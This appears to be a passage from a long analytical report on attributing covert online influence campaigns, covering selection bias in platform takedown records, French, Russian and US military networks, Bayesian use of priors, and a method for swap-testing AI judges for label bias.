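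Google named Ukraine as the origin of only one pro-Ukrainian campaign, which had 239 channels in English and Russian. Four others, with 750 channels between them, posted in Ukrainian in support of Ukraine, and Google gave no origin for any of them. Google linked all the pro-Russian campaigns in Russian to Russia. It may have had better evidence in those cases, since language alone doesn't establish where an operator is. It also gave no origin for two Ukrainian-language campaigns against the Ukrainian government, so the missing origins don't all favour Kyiv. But a count of operations "linked to Ukraine" would include one pro-Ukrainian campaign and leave out four that may belong there.

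Entries with no named origin rose from 10% of the total in the first quarter to 49% in the second. Many concerned domestic politics in countries such as Indonesia and South Korea. The bulletins don't explain the jump, so a fall in any country's share after March could reflect a change in how Google labels campaigns.

Meta publishes fuller case studies, which show that a network's country of origin can be a poor guide to its sponsor. One network in its August report originated in France and Spain, where freelancers were probably working for Russians who wanted to hide their role. Another, from Israel, had more than 1,200 Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta judged that it was a hired operation with several clients, whom Meta did not name. Meta traced a pro-Ukrainian network to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria. That network had 88 accounts and about 500 Instagram followers, and it used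 invented journalists to target audiences in ten countries. None of these cases shows that the government of the country named was responsible.

### How a campaign gets into the record

A campaign counts towards a country's total only if somebody runs it, an investigator detects it, the investigator attributes it to that country, and a company or researcher publishes the finding. Each step can lose cases:

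expected entries = campaigns run × P(detected) × P(attributed, if detected) × P(published, if attributed)

The attribution step may greatly affect country totals. Over the half-year, 87 of Google's 249 entries named no origin, so those campaigns were disclosed but added nothing to any country's total. When a company detects a campaign and doesn't disclose it, outsiders don't know that a case is missing.

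Suppose that investigators detect 80% of Russian campaigns, and that half of those end up attributed and published. A Russian campaign then has a 40% chance of entering the record. Suppose that the figures for American campaigns are 40% and a quarter, which gives a 10% chance. Google's 26 Russian and 2 American entries from the first quarter would then imply:

- Russian campaigns run: 26 ÷ 0.40 = 65
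- American campaigns run: 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20

The ratio shrinks from 13:1 to 3.25:1. The percentages are invented, but only their ratio affects the result. If the side with more recorded campaigns is four times as likely to have its campaigns caught and published, the true ratio is a quarter of the recorded one. Here, that fourfold difference comes from two modest differences, each a factor of two.

The correction could also go the other way. American companies may find it easier to investigate operators in the United States, where they know the language and the local firms. If an American campaign were twice as likely as a Russian one to enter the record, the true ratio would be 26 Russian campaigns for every American one. The two countries would be equally active only if a Russian campaign were 13 times as likely to enter it. That would be a big difference in detection, but nobody has measured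 the actual difference.

The ratio is also unstable because the counts are small. One more American entry in the first quarter would have reduced it from 13:1 to less than 9:1. As with the suspensions of Trump and Biden supporters, unequal totals alone can't show whether the companies applied different standards.

### French and Russian networks in the Central African Republic

On 15 December 2020, Facebook removed a French network and two Russian ones under the same policy. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia*, Gleicher and Agranovich (2020) reported that the French network and one of the Russian networks had argued with each other online, which their team had never seen before. Both were active in the Central African Republic, where an election was approaching.

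The two networks were similar in size, but the Russian one had a much larger audience. The French network had 84 Facebook accounts, 6 pages, 9 groups and 14 Instagram accounts. The opposing Russian network had 61 Facebook accounts, 29 pages, 7 groups and one Instagram account. About 4,700 accounts followed the French pages, compared with 263,000 for the Russian ones, 56 times as many. The Russian operators also spent about $38,000 on advertising. The other Russian network, which focused on Libya, Sudan and Syria, had 5.7 million followers, and its operators spent $186,000 on advertising.

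Facebook gave researchers at Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory access to the accounts before removing them. Their report, *More-Troll Kombat*, traces much of the French campaign to an earlier takedown in October 2019, when Facebook exposed several African networks connected to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Internet Research Agency. Within weeks, the French operators launched fake accounts that claimed to expose fake news and wrote almost entirely about Russian trolls.

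Between January and March 2020 the Russian operation rebuilt its presence with more than 40 new accounts and pages. The two sides posted in the same groups and befriended each other's fake accounts. They also accused each other of fakery, which Graphika and Stanford say they did "with complete accuracy and utter hypocrisy". One of Prigozhin's mining companies had sponsored a children's cartoon in which a Russian bear rescues an African lion from hyenas, and the French operators made a cartoon mocking it.

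The two operations used similar methods, including stolen profile pictures, doctored evidence and false accusations. But the Russian operation recruited local people, some of whom may not have known who they were working for, and wrote heavily about the election. The French operation avoided electoral politics. Its main group in the country, "anti fake news Centrafrique", had 34 followers, while a Russian page devoted to the country's president had 50,000.

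A judge applying one standard should give the French and Russian networks the same mark for using fake accounts and give the Russian one a higher mark for reach. France may have had the better motive, because it was responding to an operation that had started first. Graphika and Stanford reject that defence, arguing that using "good fakes" against bad ones deepens public distrust and tends to backfire when discovered.

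Facebook worded its two attributions with similar care. Gleicher and Agranovich reported links to "individuals associated with French military" on the French side and to individuals associated with past Internet Research Agency activity on the Russian side. Facebook didn't blame the French government or the military as an institution, and the outside researchers found no evidence of institutional involvement. Facebook told the Associated Press that it had never before acted against a network tied to individuals associated with a Western government, though by then it had announced more than 100 takedowns (*Facebook removes French, Russian accounts active in Africa*).

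A month earlier, President Macron had accused Russia and Turkey of paying people to stir up anti-French feeling in Africa. Russia's foreign ministry replied that Moscow aimed to fight such disinformation. According to The Moscow Times (2020), Russia did not comment on Facebook's findings.

### The pro-Western network of 2022

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed overlapping sets of accounts that had promoted American interests in Central Asia, the Middle East, Iran and Afghanistan. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) analysed the accounts and called them the most extensive covert pro-Western operation open-source researchers had examined. Twitter supplied 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts, then added 24 accounts and 103,385 tweets just before publication. Meta supplied data on 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, 2 groups and 26 Instagram accounts.

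The Twitter data included both open and covert activity. Some accounts belonged to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a US military programme that ran foreign-language news sites and acknowledged its sponsor. The rest came from a series of covert campaigns over nearly five years, and Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory concentrated on those.

The covert operators used the same methods as their rivals. They created fake people with AI-generated faces, set up sham news outlets, promoted hashtags and started online petitions. One outlet, Intergazeta, copied articles with small changes from the BBC's Russian service and Meduza, a Russian news site. Accounts in several groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a strong sign of automation. The messages attacked Russia for killing civilians in Ukraine and criticised China's treatment of Muslim minorities. Some posts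 linked to ordinary news reports.

Few people responded. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. But two Facebook videos attracted hundreds of thousands of views, one about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols and the other about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared their connection to the US military.

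At first, the companies were vaguer about the operator than Facebook had been in the French case. Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as "presumptive countries of origin", Meta listed the United States, and neither named an organisation. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory didn't name one either, though they found some links to the US military, including an account that posed as an individual in Iraq but had once claimed to operate on the military's behalf. They lacked the technical data to say how the open and covert activity were related. That November, Meta reported links to individuals associated with the US military, which was roughly as specific as Facebook's attribution in the French case.

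Facebook's transparency pages placed the administrators of four of the Central Asian pages in France, although Meta said the network originated in the United States. An outsider who relied on this public location data could have counted the network under the wrong country.

The Pentagon responded to the exposure. According to DiResta's *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026), the Washington Post reported a month later that the military's clandestine online operations were under broad review, reportedly on the orders of Colin Kahl, then the under secretary of defense for policy. Officials worried that fake personas would damage American credibility even when the information was true. DiResta co-wrote the 2022 report and so has a stake in its influence.

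### American campaigns outside the takedown lists

Two news investigations describe American campaigns that platforms knew about before the public did. In December 2022 the journalist Lee Fang reported in The Intercept, citing internal Twitter emails, that an official at US Central Command had asked Twitter in 2017 to give special treatment to a list of Arabic-language accounts. Twitter staff exempted them from some spam and abuse controls. Some of the accounts later hid their connection to the military, and Fang reported that executives knew of covert military accounts by 2020 but left many of them online. The original favour doesn't prove that Twitter agreed to protect a secret campaign, since the accounts hid their connection only later, but it is harder to defend leaving covert accounts online once executives knew about them.

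In June 2024 Chris Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters reported that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit China's Sinovac Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines. The campaign began in 2020, spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, and ended in 2021. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, which the company removed after the reporters asked about them. According to Reuters, Facebook had recognised some of the military's fake accounts in 2020 and complained privately to the Pentagon.

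A senior defence official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had run secret propaganda against the Chinese vaccine, but gave no details. A Pentagon spokeswoman said that the military used social media to counter malign influence, and that China had falsely blamed the United States for the pandemic. The campaign shows why counting entries is a poor measure of harm, because discouraging vaccination in a pandemic could lead to deaths even if the network was small.

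Facebook's role illustrates the last step of the selection chain. If Reuters is right, Facebook had detected the accounts and knew who ran them, yet the public learned of the vaccine campaign from journalists four years later.

Since then, Pentagon-linked campaigns seem to have moved towards methods that takedown lists don't cover. DiResta identified seven news sites that publish for audiences in Latin America, the Middle East, Ukraine and elsewhere. The contractor General Dynamics Information Technology, which held the original contract for the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, was running Google advertisements for all seven. Four of the sites shared a tracking code with an older site that had named Central Command as its sponsor. DiResta thinks this evidence shows that the sites are linked to the contractor but doesn't prove who commissioned or controlled the content.

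The sites seem to rely on advertising instead of fake accounts to find readers. Their main accounts on X got more than 67 million views. Over 56 million of those went to 227 Spanish tweets from one outlet, Entorno Diario. Its English version posted similar material but got only 2,426 views from 135 tweets, which suggests somebody paid for the Spanish audience. About 70% of the Entorno Diario articles that DiResta recovered mentioned China or Chinese entities, and none appeared to portray Chinese involvement in the region favourably. She checked 42 of them with help from two language models and found only one major factual error.

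Buying advertisements doesn't break a rule against coordinated fake accounts, so this activity isn't counted in the American total, even though it reached far more people than the 2022 network. The activity is only partly open. Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, two of the seven, mention US government funding on their websites but not on their social media profiles. Users asked Grok, X's chatbot, dozens of times to check the posts. In the replies that DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed the individual claims but never identified the American funding. A model that relies on past takedowns to recognise propaganda could easily make the same mistake.

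### Why Russia has so many more entries

Russia probably appears so often in the removal record in large part because its operators are more active. They keep coming back after removals. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for copying the websites of real news outlets, stopped posting on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and returned in March to target Hungary's election. Meta also found new offshoots aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta, Google and Twitter have each named Russia many times, using different data.

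The companies exchange leads, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Google credits Meta with tips about several campaigns, and Meta found the network behind the fictitious International Burke Institute after hearing from OpenAI. The firms are also all American, and if they overlook the same kinds of campaigns, adding up their totals won't show it.

Russian operations may also be easier to find because investigators have already found so many. Gleicher and Agranovich wrote that the more defenders learn about an operator's habits, the earlier they catch its later campaigns. They found the Russian network in the Central African Republic through its links to the one Facebook had removed in 2019. Investigators have no such leads for a country whose operations they have never found. An early difference in attention to two countries could therefore grow into a large difference in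 the number of removals, even if both stayed equally active.

The 2022 network gives some support to this explanation, because parts of it lasted for years despite crude signs of automation. Investigators may have looked less hard for pro-Western accounts, or the accounts may have had too few readers to draw complaints. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory noted that research on influence operations had overwhelmingly focused on authoritarian countries. None of this implies bad faith, since learning an operator's habits is a sensible way to catch it again.

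The evidence that companies are reluctant to expose allies comes mainly from the two investigations into the US military. They suggest that companies sometimes handled an American operation privately when they would probably have announced a Russian one. But Facebook named the French military connection, both companies gave outside researchers data on the pro-Western network, and Google and Meta have since published cases linked to the United States, Israel and Ukraine. That record is consistent with occasional reluctance, especially when the operator is the company's own government, but not with a general policy of protecting allies.

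Leaving even a few cases unpublished can distort the comparison, especially if they come from the side with fewer entries. If Google had left out five American campaigns in the first half of 2026, the true count would be 54 Russian campaigns to 10 American ones, half the published ratio. Leaving out five Russian campaigns would have barely changed the ratio. Nothing suggests that Google did either.

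Russia therefore probably runs more covert networks of fake accounts abroad than the United States does. The record doesn't show whether it runs three times as many or thirteen times as many, so a prior based on these totals should allow for that whole range. The record also covers only this one method of influence, so a government could drop out of it by switching to advertisements.

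## When the party's name is legitimate evidence

If Russia runs more covert networks than the United States, then learning that Russia is the suspect should make a judge think its involvement more likely. A judge who never learns the name will be wrong more often. This is the strongest objection to ignoring names, because it rests on accuracy and not on anyone's view of which government is worse.

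Ignoring such background rates is called the base-rate fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) illustrates it with a defendant whose blood matches blood from a crime scene. An expert testifies that 5% of unrelated people would match by chance, and a careless juror concludes that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source. If the probability that the defendant was the source was 1% before the test, the match raises it to about 17%.

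### The same evidence against two suspects

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the name contributes. In its odds form, it is:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The prior odds are the odds before the judge sees the evidence in this case, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of finding that evidence if the suspect is responsible, divided by the probability of finding it if the suspect isn't.

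Suppose that, before seeing any evidence about two networks, an investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that Russia ran the first and a 10% chance that the United States ran the second. (Both figures are invented.) The investigator then finds evidence about each network that is ten times as likely if the suspected government is responsible as if it is not.

| | Russia suspected | United States suspected |
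|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 60% | 10% |
| Prior odds | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Posterior odds | 15 to 1 | 10 to 9 |
| Posterior probability | about 94% | about 53% |

The investigator gave the evidence equal weight in both cases, multiplying the odds by ten, but started from different odds. An investigator who applied the same 90% threshold to both governments would name Russia but not the United States. To reach 94%, the American case would need evidence 135 times more likely if the United States were responsible than if it were not.

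Counting cases shows why the difference can be justified. Imagine 1,000 networks where Russia is the suspect and 1,000 where the United States is, with the evidence appearing in 80% of the networks the suspect ran and 8% of the others. The evidence would appear in 512 of the Russian cases, and Russia would have run 480 of those networks. It would appear in 152 of the American cases, but the United States would have run only 80. A judge who ignored the names and started both suspects at 50% would report a 91% probability that the suspect ran each of these networks, which is slightly too low for Russia and far too high for the United States.

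With the same numbers, using the prior also has troubling results. At a 90% threshold, the investigator would wrongly accuse Russia over 32 of the 400 networks it didn't run, but would never accuse the United States, even over the networks it did run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this objection for criminal trials: if members of one group start with a higher prior, innocent members face a greater risk of conviction on the same evidence.

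### Judging one suspect by a group's record

Philosophers of law disagree about whether group rates should count against an individual at all. *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (Ross, 2021) describes two standard cases. In one, 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner didn't. In the other, an unidentified bus injures a pedestrian on a route where one company runs 75% of the buses. Many people think these statistics aren't enough for a court to punish any particular prisoner or hold the company liable, even though courts accept eyewitnesses who may be less reliable.

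In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) defend that reluctance. They argue that a group rate can support the claim that someone committed a crime of a certain type, but not that the person committed this particular crime. Their example is a real case from 1994, in which a package of drugs arrived at the address of two Hmong brothers in Minneapolis. According to police data, 95% of smuggling cases in the city involved people of Hmong ancestry, who made up 6% of the population. That seems to give a likelihood ratio of about 15. If the package alone made the brothers' guilt 50% probable, their ancestry would raise it to 93%.

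Di Bello and colleagues reject that step because a rate for all crimes of one type may not hold in the circumstances of a particular crime. In an invented example, people with previous convictions commit 74% of all burglaries but only 40% of daytime burglaries in wealthy areas. Similarly, Russia's share of all known networks is weak evidence of who is behind Spanish-language articles hostile to China. DiResta found such articles on sites linked to a Pentagon contractor.

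Their argument shows that a general rate can be the wrong number, but it is less convincing as a reason to give group rates no weight. In the burglary example, if 1% of the population has a previous conviction, the likelihood ratio falls from 74 to 40, which is still strong evidence. Di Bello and colleagues reply that we seldom know the rate for the particular circumstances, and that averaging over the possibilities is no substitute. They compare this to relying on an eyewitness without knowing the distance or the lighting. That is a good reason to be very uncertain about a prior, but not to treat Russia and Luxembourg as equally likely suspects.

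Ross thinks courts may sometimes rely on statistics alone, and points out that DNA evidence is statistical. Smiciklas, of Northwestern University's law school, argues that American law doesn't generally disfavor statistical proof and mainly requires it to be reliable. But Ross makes an exception for some demographic statistics. Even if women committed 99.9% of games-console thefts, Ross argues, that statistic shouldn't be enough to convict a particular woman, because repeated use of such figures would oppress the group.

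A government's past operations are more like a burglar's criminal record than an ethnic crime rate, because the same institutions may have ordered both the past operations and the new one. The comparison fails when a model applies the Russian government's record to people who write in Russian. Almost none of them work for a covert campaign, and the model's mistakes would harm them.

Ross also observes that individuals can hedge when they have only statistics, but a court must reach a verdict. A model that reports a probability of 53% is hedging, so it has less reason than a court to exclude group rates. A platform that must either remove a network or leave it up is in a position more like a court's.

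Courts also require a minimum amount of evidence, a safeguard that suits models well. The prosecution has to produce enough evidence to justify a hearing before a jury can weigh the case, and Scottish criminal law requires two independent sources for crucial facts. Requiring two independent kinds of evidence before a model says where a campaign came from serves the same purpose. Without that rule, a model that starts out 95% confident that Russia is responsible could pass a 90% threshold for naming Russia before learning anything about the network.

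### Choosing the prior

One way to avoid arguing over priors is to give every suspect the same one. *ARCANE* (2026), a proposed system for attributing cyberattacks, starts each of N suspects at a probability of 1/N and updates as evidence accumulates. The result depends on how someone writes the list of suspects, so the method is less neutral than it looks. If the suspects are Russia, the United States and "someone else", Russia starts at 33%. Replacing "someone else" with eight named governments lowers Russia to 10% without any new information about Russia. Evidence ten times likelier if Russia is responsible than if it isn't would then raise Russia to 53% instead of 83%.

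Taking the prior from the public record of removals creates a different problem, because any skew in the record biases the verdict. Suppose Russia and the United States are the only plausible suspects, and the evidence is ten times more likely if the United States is responsible. With Google's recorded ratio of 13 to 1 as the prior, Russia is still the more likely culprit, at 57%. With the hypothetical corrected ratio of 3.25 to 1, the United States becomes the more likely culprit, at 75%.

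Since nobody knows the right correction, a model should try a range of priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Minnesota paternity case in which a random man had a 1 in 1,121 chance of matching the child's genes. The defendant's match made him at least 90% likely to be the father for any prior above about 0.8%, so the court didn't need an exact figure. In the two cases above, evidence 1,000 times likelier if the suspect was responsible than if not would raise both probabilities above 99%. If the evidence is only ten times likelier, the answer still depends on the prior. If reasonable priors fall on both sides of the threshold for naming someone, the model should report that the operator is unknown.

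### Counting the name twice

In Bayes' rule, the name affects only the prior odds. A judge counts the name twice if it also changes how strong the evidence looks. For example, a model might read a clumsy English sentence as a Russian speaker's mistake when the suspect is Russian, but as a typing error when the suspect is American.

Double counting the prior can have a large effect. Suppose a judge multiplies by the prior odds once at the start and again while reading the evidence. The probability for Russia, the usual suspect, rises only from 94% to 96%, but the probability for the United States, a less usual suspect, falls from 53% to 11%.

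*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) shows how the error can push two people's beliefs further apart. In its example, one person starts out 75% confident of a claim and another 25% confident. Both see the same evidence: three clear signs for the claim, one against it and three ambiguous signs. Each clear sign is twice as likely to point the right way as the wrong way. If both ignore the ambiguous signs, they end up at 92% and 57%. If each reads every ambiguous sign as support for whatever currently seems more likely to them, they end up at 99% and 14%.

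Fryer and colleagues then asked more than 600 people to read research summaries about climate change and the death penalty. Participants' earlier beliefs predicted how they interpreted the summaries, and more than half moved further from the average view on at least one topic.

Language models may make a similar mistake. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's initial belief predicts how its belief changes as it reasons. Ideally it shouldn't, because a reasoner who could foresee the change should already have made it. They fitted this line:

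change in belief = M × initial belief + constant + error

A positive M means that higher initial beliefs tend to rise relative to lower ones. M was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning, averaging 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for debates from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. At an M of 0.1, the gap between two beliefs that start 50 percentage points apart tends to widen by five points with each step.

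The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now old, and He and colleagues studied the models' own reasoning more than their response to outside evidence. The more recent *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found no such entrenchment. New data seemed to overwrite most of a model's prior belief at the first step, which is closer to the base-rate fallacy. Neither paper tested attribution, so a model could make either mistake when assessing an influence campaign.

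A party's reputation can also be mistaken for new evidence. Two weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, 51 former intelligence officials issued a *Public Statement on the Hunter Biden Emails* (2020), about messages said to belong to Joe Biden's son. They wrote that the emails' emergence had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", but acknowledged that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Their main reasons were Russia's aims and past methods, which belong in the prior.

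They also offered more specific clues. Russian hackers had reportedly broken into Burisma, the Ukrainian company on whose board Hunter Biden sat. Rudy Giuliani, who supplied the emails to the New York Post, had received material about the company from a Ukrainian politician whom the US Treasury had identified as a Russian agent. FBI investigators had concluded in 2019 that the laptop at the centre of the story was Hunter Biden's, and by May 2023 no evidence of a Russian scheme had surfaced publicly.

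The officials were open about their lack of evidence, but a model that learned only the phrase "classic earmarks" could treat a prior as a finding. The officials also wrote that they didn't know whether the emails were genuine, and noted that Russia spreads accurate information as well as false. So even if they were right to suspect Russia, that would not have shown that the emails were fake.

### Verdicts that confirm themselves

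A prior can also grow stronger without new evidence. In *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018) told 255 people about two fictional nations testing missiles. One nation had succeeded in one of six tests and the other in four of six. Another missile then exploded successfully on their border, and nobody knew who had launched it.

The explosion should raise the estimated success rate of both nations by about the same amount. The weaker nation is less likely to have launched the missile, but a success would raise its estimate more. Among people who weren't asked who had launched it, only 14% raised both estimates equally, while 35% raised only the stronger nation's. The mistake came when people updated the nations' records. They may have judged the launch itself correctly, since those who estimated the probability that the stronger nation was responsible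 gave an average of 78%, close to the correct 80%.

Something similar could happen with influence campaigns. Suppose a record contains 100 networks, 60 of them Russian, and investigators find another 100 with no evidence of who ran them. If a judge assigns each new network to Russia as the most likely suspect, Russia's share rises to 160 of 200, or 80%. After another 100 such networks, it reaches 87%. Counting each new network as 0.6 of a Russian case would have kept the share at 60%. Published verdicts can also become training text for later models, which could then start with the inflated figure.

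New operators can make the problem worse. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) warns that tools for attributing cyberattacks tend to assign unfamiliar behaviour to the nearest known group instead of recognising a new one. If tools for attributing influence campaigns do the same, a new government's first campaign could be added to Russia's record. A record meant to supply priors should therefore store the strength of the evidence in each case separately from the verdict, and leave out cases decided mainly on the prior.

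### An outlet's record and its nationality

Names also matter when a judge is deciding whether to believe a factual claim. If an outlet has repeatedly invented stories, readers have good reason not to take its next one on trust. That reason is strongest when the fabrications are recent, independently documented, and about similar subjects. The subject matters because a newspaper that invents battlefield reports may still print accurate football scores.

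A judge who distrusts a report shouldn't treat it as evidence for the opposite. If an outlet would publish a story whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio of its report is 1, so the report shouldn't change the judge's view in either direction. If the story comes with evidence the judge can check directly, such as a court document, the document's authenticity matters more than the outlet's reputation.

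Nationality is a poorer guide because it groups together outlets with very different records. Suppose fact-checkers examine 100 claims from each of two outlets in one country and find that one fabricated 40 and the other 2. Judging both by the 21% average would make the first seem more reliable than it is and the second less reliable.

Choosing which group to judge something by is what philosophers call the reference class problem. Charles Shonubi, whom police caught smuggling heroin into New York in 1991, was both a courier from Nigeria and a toll collector. Judging him by each group would give a different estimate of how much heroin he had carried on earlier trips. A common answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled".

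For a news outlet, that usually means its own record. If the outlet is too new to have one, a judge can look at other outlets with the same operator, and then at outlets with similar ownership. Nationality should be the last resort. Old records should count for less, since editors and owners change. *ARCANE* similarly gives a match with a past cyberattack less weight the longer ago the attack took place.

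### Where the name may count

The party's name can help a judge infer who ran a campaign, but it can't change whether a text uses a deceptive technique. Impersonation is a partial exception because the judge needs to know something about the author. A comment signed by "a nurse in Ohio" is deceptive only if someone else wrote it. But the judge just needs to establish that the identity is false, whichever government invented it.

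When scoring severity, a judge may use the party's name to find evidence about its resources or plans, such as a leaked order to keep attacking an election, but the name shouldn't affect the score for reach.

Di Bello and colleagues accept motive as evidence about a specific crime when it comes from the facts of the case, such as a documented conflict between the defendant and the victim. An internal plan to influence a particular vote is evidence of that kind. A campaign's usefulness to Moscow is much weaker evidence. It is also circular to infer a motive from Russia's supposed involvement and then use that motive to show that Russia was involved.

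| Judgement | May the party's name count? | What the judge must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | No. For impersonation, only whether the claimed identity is false | Whether the judge knew the name when scoring; any evidence of a false identity |
| Truth | Only through the source's own record, when direct checking is impossible; nationality only as a last resort | The record used, its dates and who checked it |
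| Operator | Yes, once, as a prior | The prior and where it came from, the strength of the evidence, and the result under other reasonable priors |
| Severity | Not for reach; for future risk, only through documented resources or plans | A separate score for reach, and the criterion used for future risk |
| Motive | Yes, as background, but not as proof of who the operator was | Whether the motive comes from evidence in this case or from the party's general aims |

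## How to build a swap test

A campaign's score for technique or reach shouldn't depend on the party's name, which gives outsiders a way to test a model. They can keep the description of a campaign fixed, change only the country named as its sponsor and see whether the score changes. The label effect is the average change over many cases:

label effect = (1/n) × Σ [J(xᵢ, a) − J(xᵢ, b)]

Here J is the judge's score, xᵢ is the i-th case, a and b are two party labels, and n is the number of cases. If a model scores a network of fake accounts 4 out of 5 for deception when it is labeled Chinese and 3 when it is labeled American, that case contributes +1.

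Swapping the label should leave a model's answer unchanged only if the label is irrelevant to the question. A swap test therefore works better for questions about a campaign's technique than for questions about who ran it, because a government's record can be legitimate evidence of who was responsible.

### Where the method comes from

Labour economists used the same idea long before language models existed. They sent employers identical résumés under different names, and those with White-sounding names received more call-backs than those with Black-sounding names. Young and Matthews (2026) describe this research in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, an audit of medical advice from AI models.

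Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the idea a formal definition for machine learning. A decision is fair to a person if its probability would be the same had that person belonged to a different group:

P(decision if group = a | what we know about the person) = P(decision if group = a′ | what we know about the person)

This definition involves changing a person's group and everything that follows from it. In one example, members of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars treats members of that race unfairly, even if it never looks at race. Changing only the race on a customer's form wouldn't expose the problem, because the car would still be red.

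The full definition is hard to apply to governments because nobody can say what Russia's campaigns would look like if Russia were the United States. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), Garg, Perot and colleagues made the idea more practical by changing only the words that name a group. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Under their definition, a classifier passes if no such swap changes its score by more than a set tolerance.

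Two years later, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that made swaps a routine software check. Its invariance tests change a detail that shouldn't affect the output and count how often the output changes. One test replaced place names in tweets to airlines, such as "Cuba" with "Canada", and checked whether the sentiment rating stayed the same. Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed between 7.0% and 20.8% of the time. An invariance test doesn't require anyone to know the correct rating, which makes it useful for testing ratings of propaganda, because experts often disagree about how to score it.

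### Writing the cases and choosing the labels

Each case should describe a campaign that either party could plausibly have run. For example, a contractor runs 60 Facebook accounts that pose as bus drivers in Lima and post accurate complaints about a port. Lima suits a comparison of China and the United States because its residents are a foreign audience for both. If the accounts posed as drivers in Ohio, the campaign would be foreign when attributed to China but domestic when attributed to the United States, so a higher score for China might reflect a legitimate criterion about foreign interference.

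If the cases are invented, the model can't answer from training data about who was really responsible. Young and Matthews wrote six hospital cases and queried the models before publishing the cases, so the exact text could not have been in the training data.

The labels should differ only in which party they name. "A contractor for the Chinese government" should be paired with "a contractor for the American government" rather than "a Virginia consultancy", which leaves out the government. A tester should also use several wordings for each party, because any one name can have associations of its own. Young and Matthews used two names for each group of patients in their own cases and ten in a public set.

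The text must not reveal the sponsor through slogans, currencies or spelling. To check this, a second model can guess the sponsor of each unlabelled case. The text probably contains clues if the model consistently guesses "China" for some cases and "the United States" for others, but a guess of "China" every time may only reflect the model's prior.

A test with only two labels can find a gap, but it can't show whether the model is harsh on one party or lenient towards the other. An unlabelled version provides a reference point. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared ratings of the same statements when they had no stated author and when they were attributed to "a person from China". It also attributed them to "a person", which helps separate the effect of mentioning China from the effect of mentioning any author.

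An invented country can serve as another control. Suppose a model's average deception score is 3.2 with no label, 3.2 with an American label and 3.5 with a Chinese one. If the imaginary Republic of Marovia also gets 3.5, the model may be suspicious of unfamiliar governments in general. If Marovia gets 3.2, the extra suspicion is more specific to China.

Even a harmless change of wording can alter a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave a model 919 medical questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of bias. They recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, because larger edits change more answers. A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, so this comparison may hide a small but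 real effect of the swap.

For a label of one or two words, a simpler control is to put an irrelevant word in the same position. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or "standing" into the same sentences and subtracted the effect of "standing" from the effects of the racial terms.

### Running the test

The tester needs to fix the scoring rubric, including the names of its categories, before seeing any results. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured how closely a model's verdicts matched its earlier ones after a change to the instructions, using kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning gave kappas of 0.68 and 0.72 for two kinds of verdict. Replacing the category names with codes such as "L1", while keeping every definition, gave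 0.57 and 0.55. Naming a category "propaganda" could therefore affect a model's verdicts separately from how the category is defined.

The order of the answer options can matter even more. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found that reversing two options changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model and how it gave its answer. A tester should randomise the order for each case and use it for both versions. Each version also needs its own conversation, because a model that sees both can make the scores match.

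Repeating identical prompts shows how much the score varies by chance, which is the noise floor. Turning off the randomness in a model's word choice reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models changed 13.3% and 13.9% of their verdicts between runs at a normal randomness setting, and 2.8% and 7.9% with it at zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running each prompt at least five times and reporting the share of cases where the verdict ever changes.

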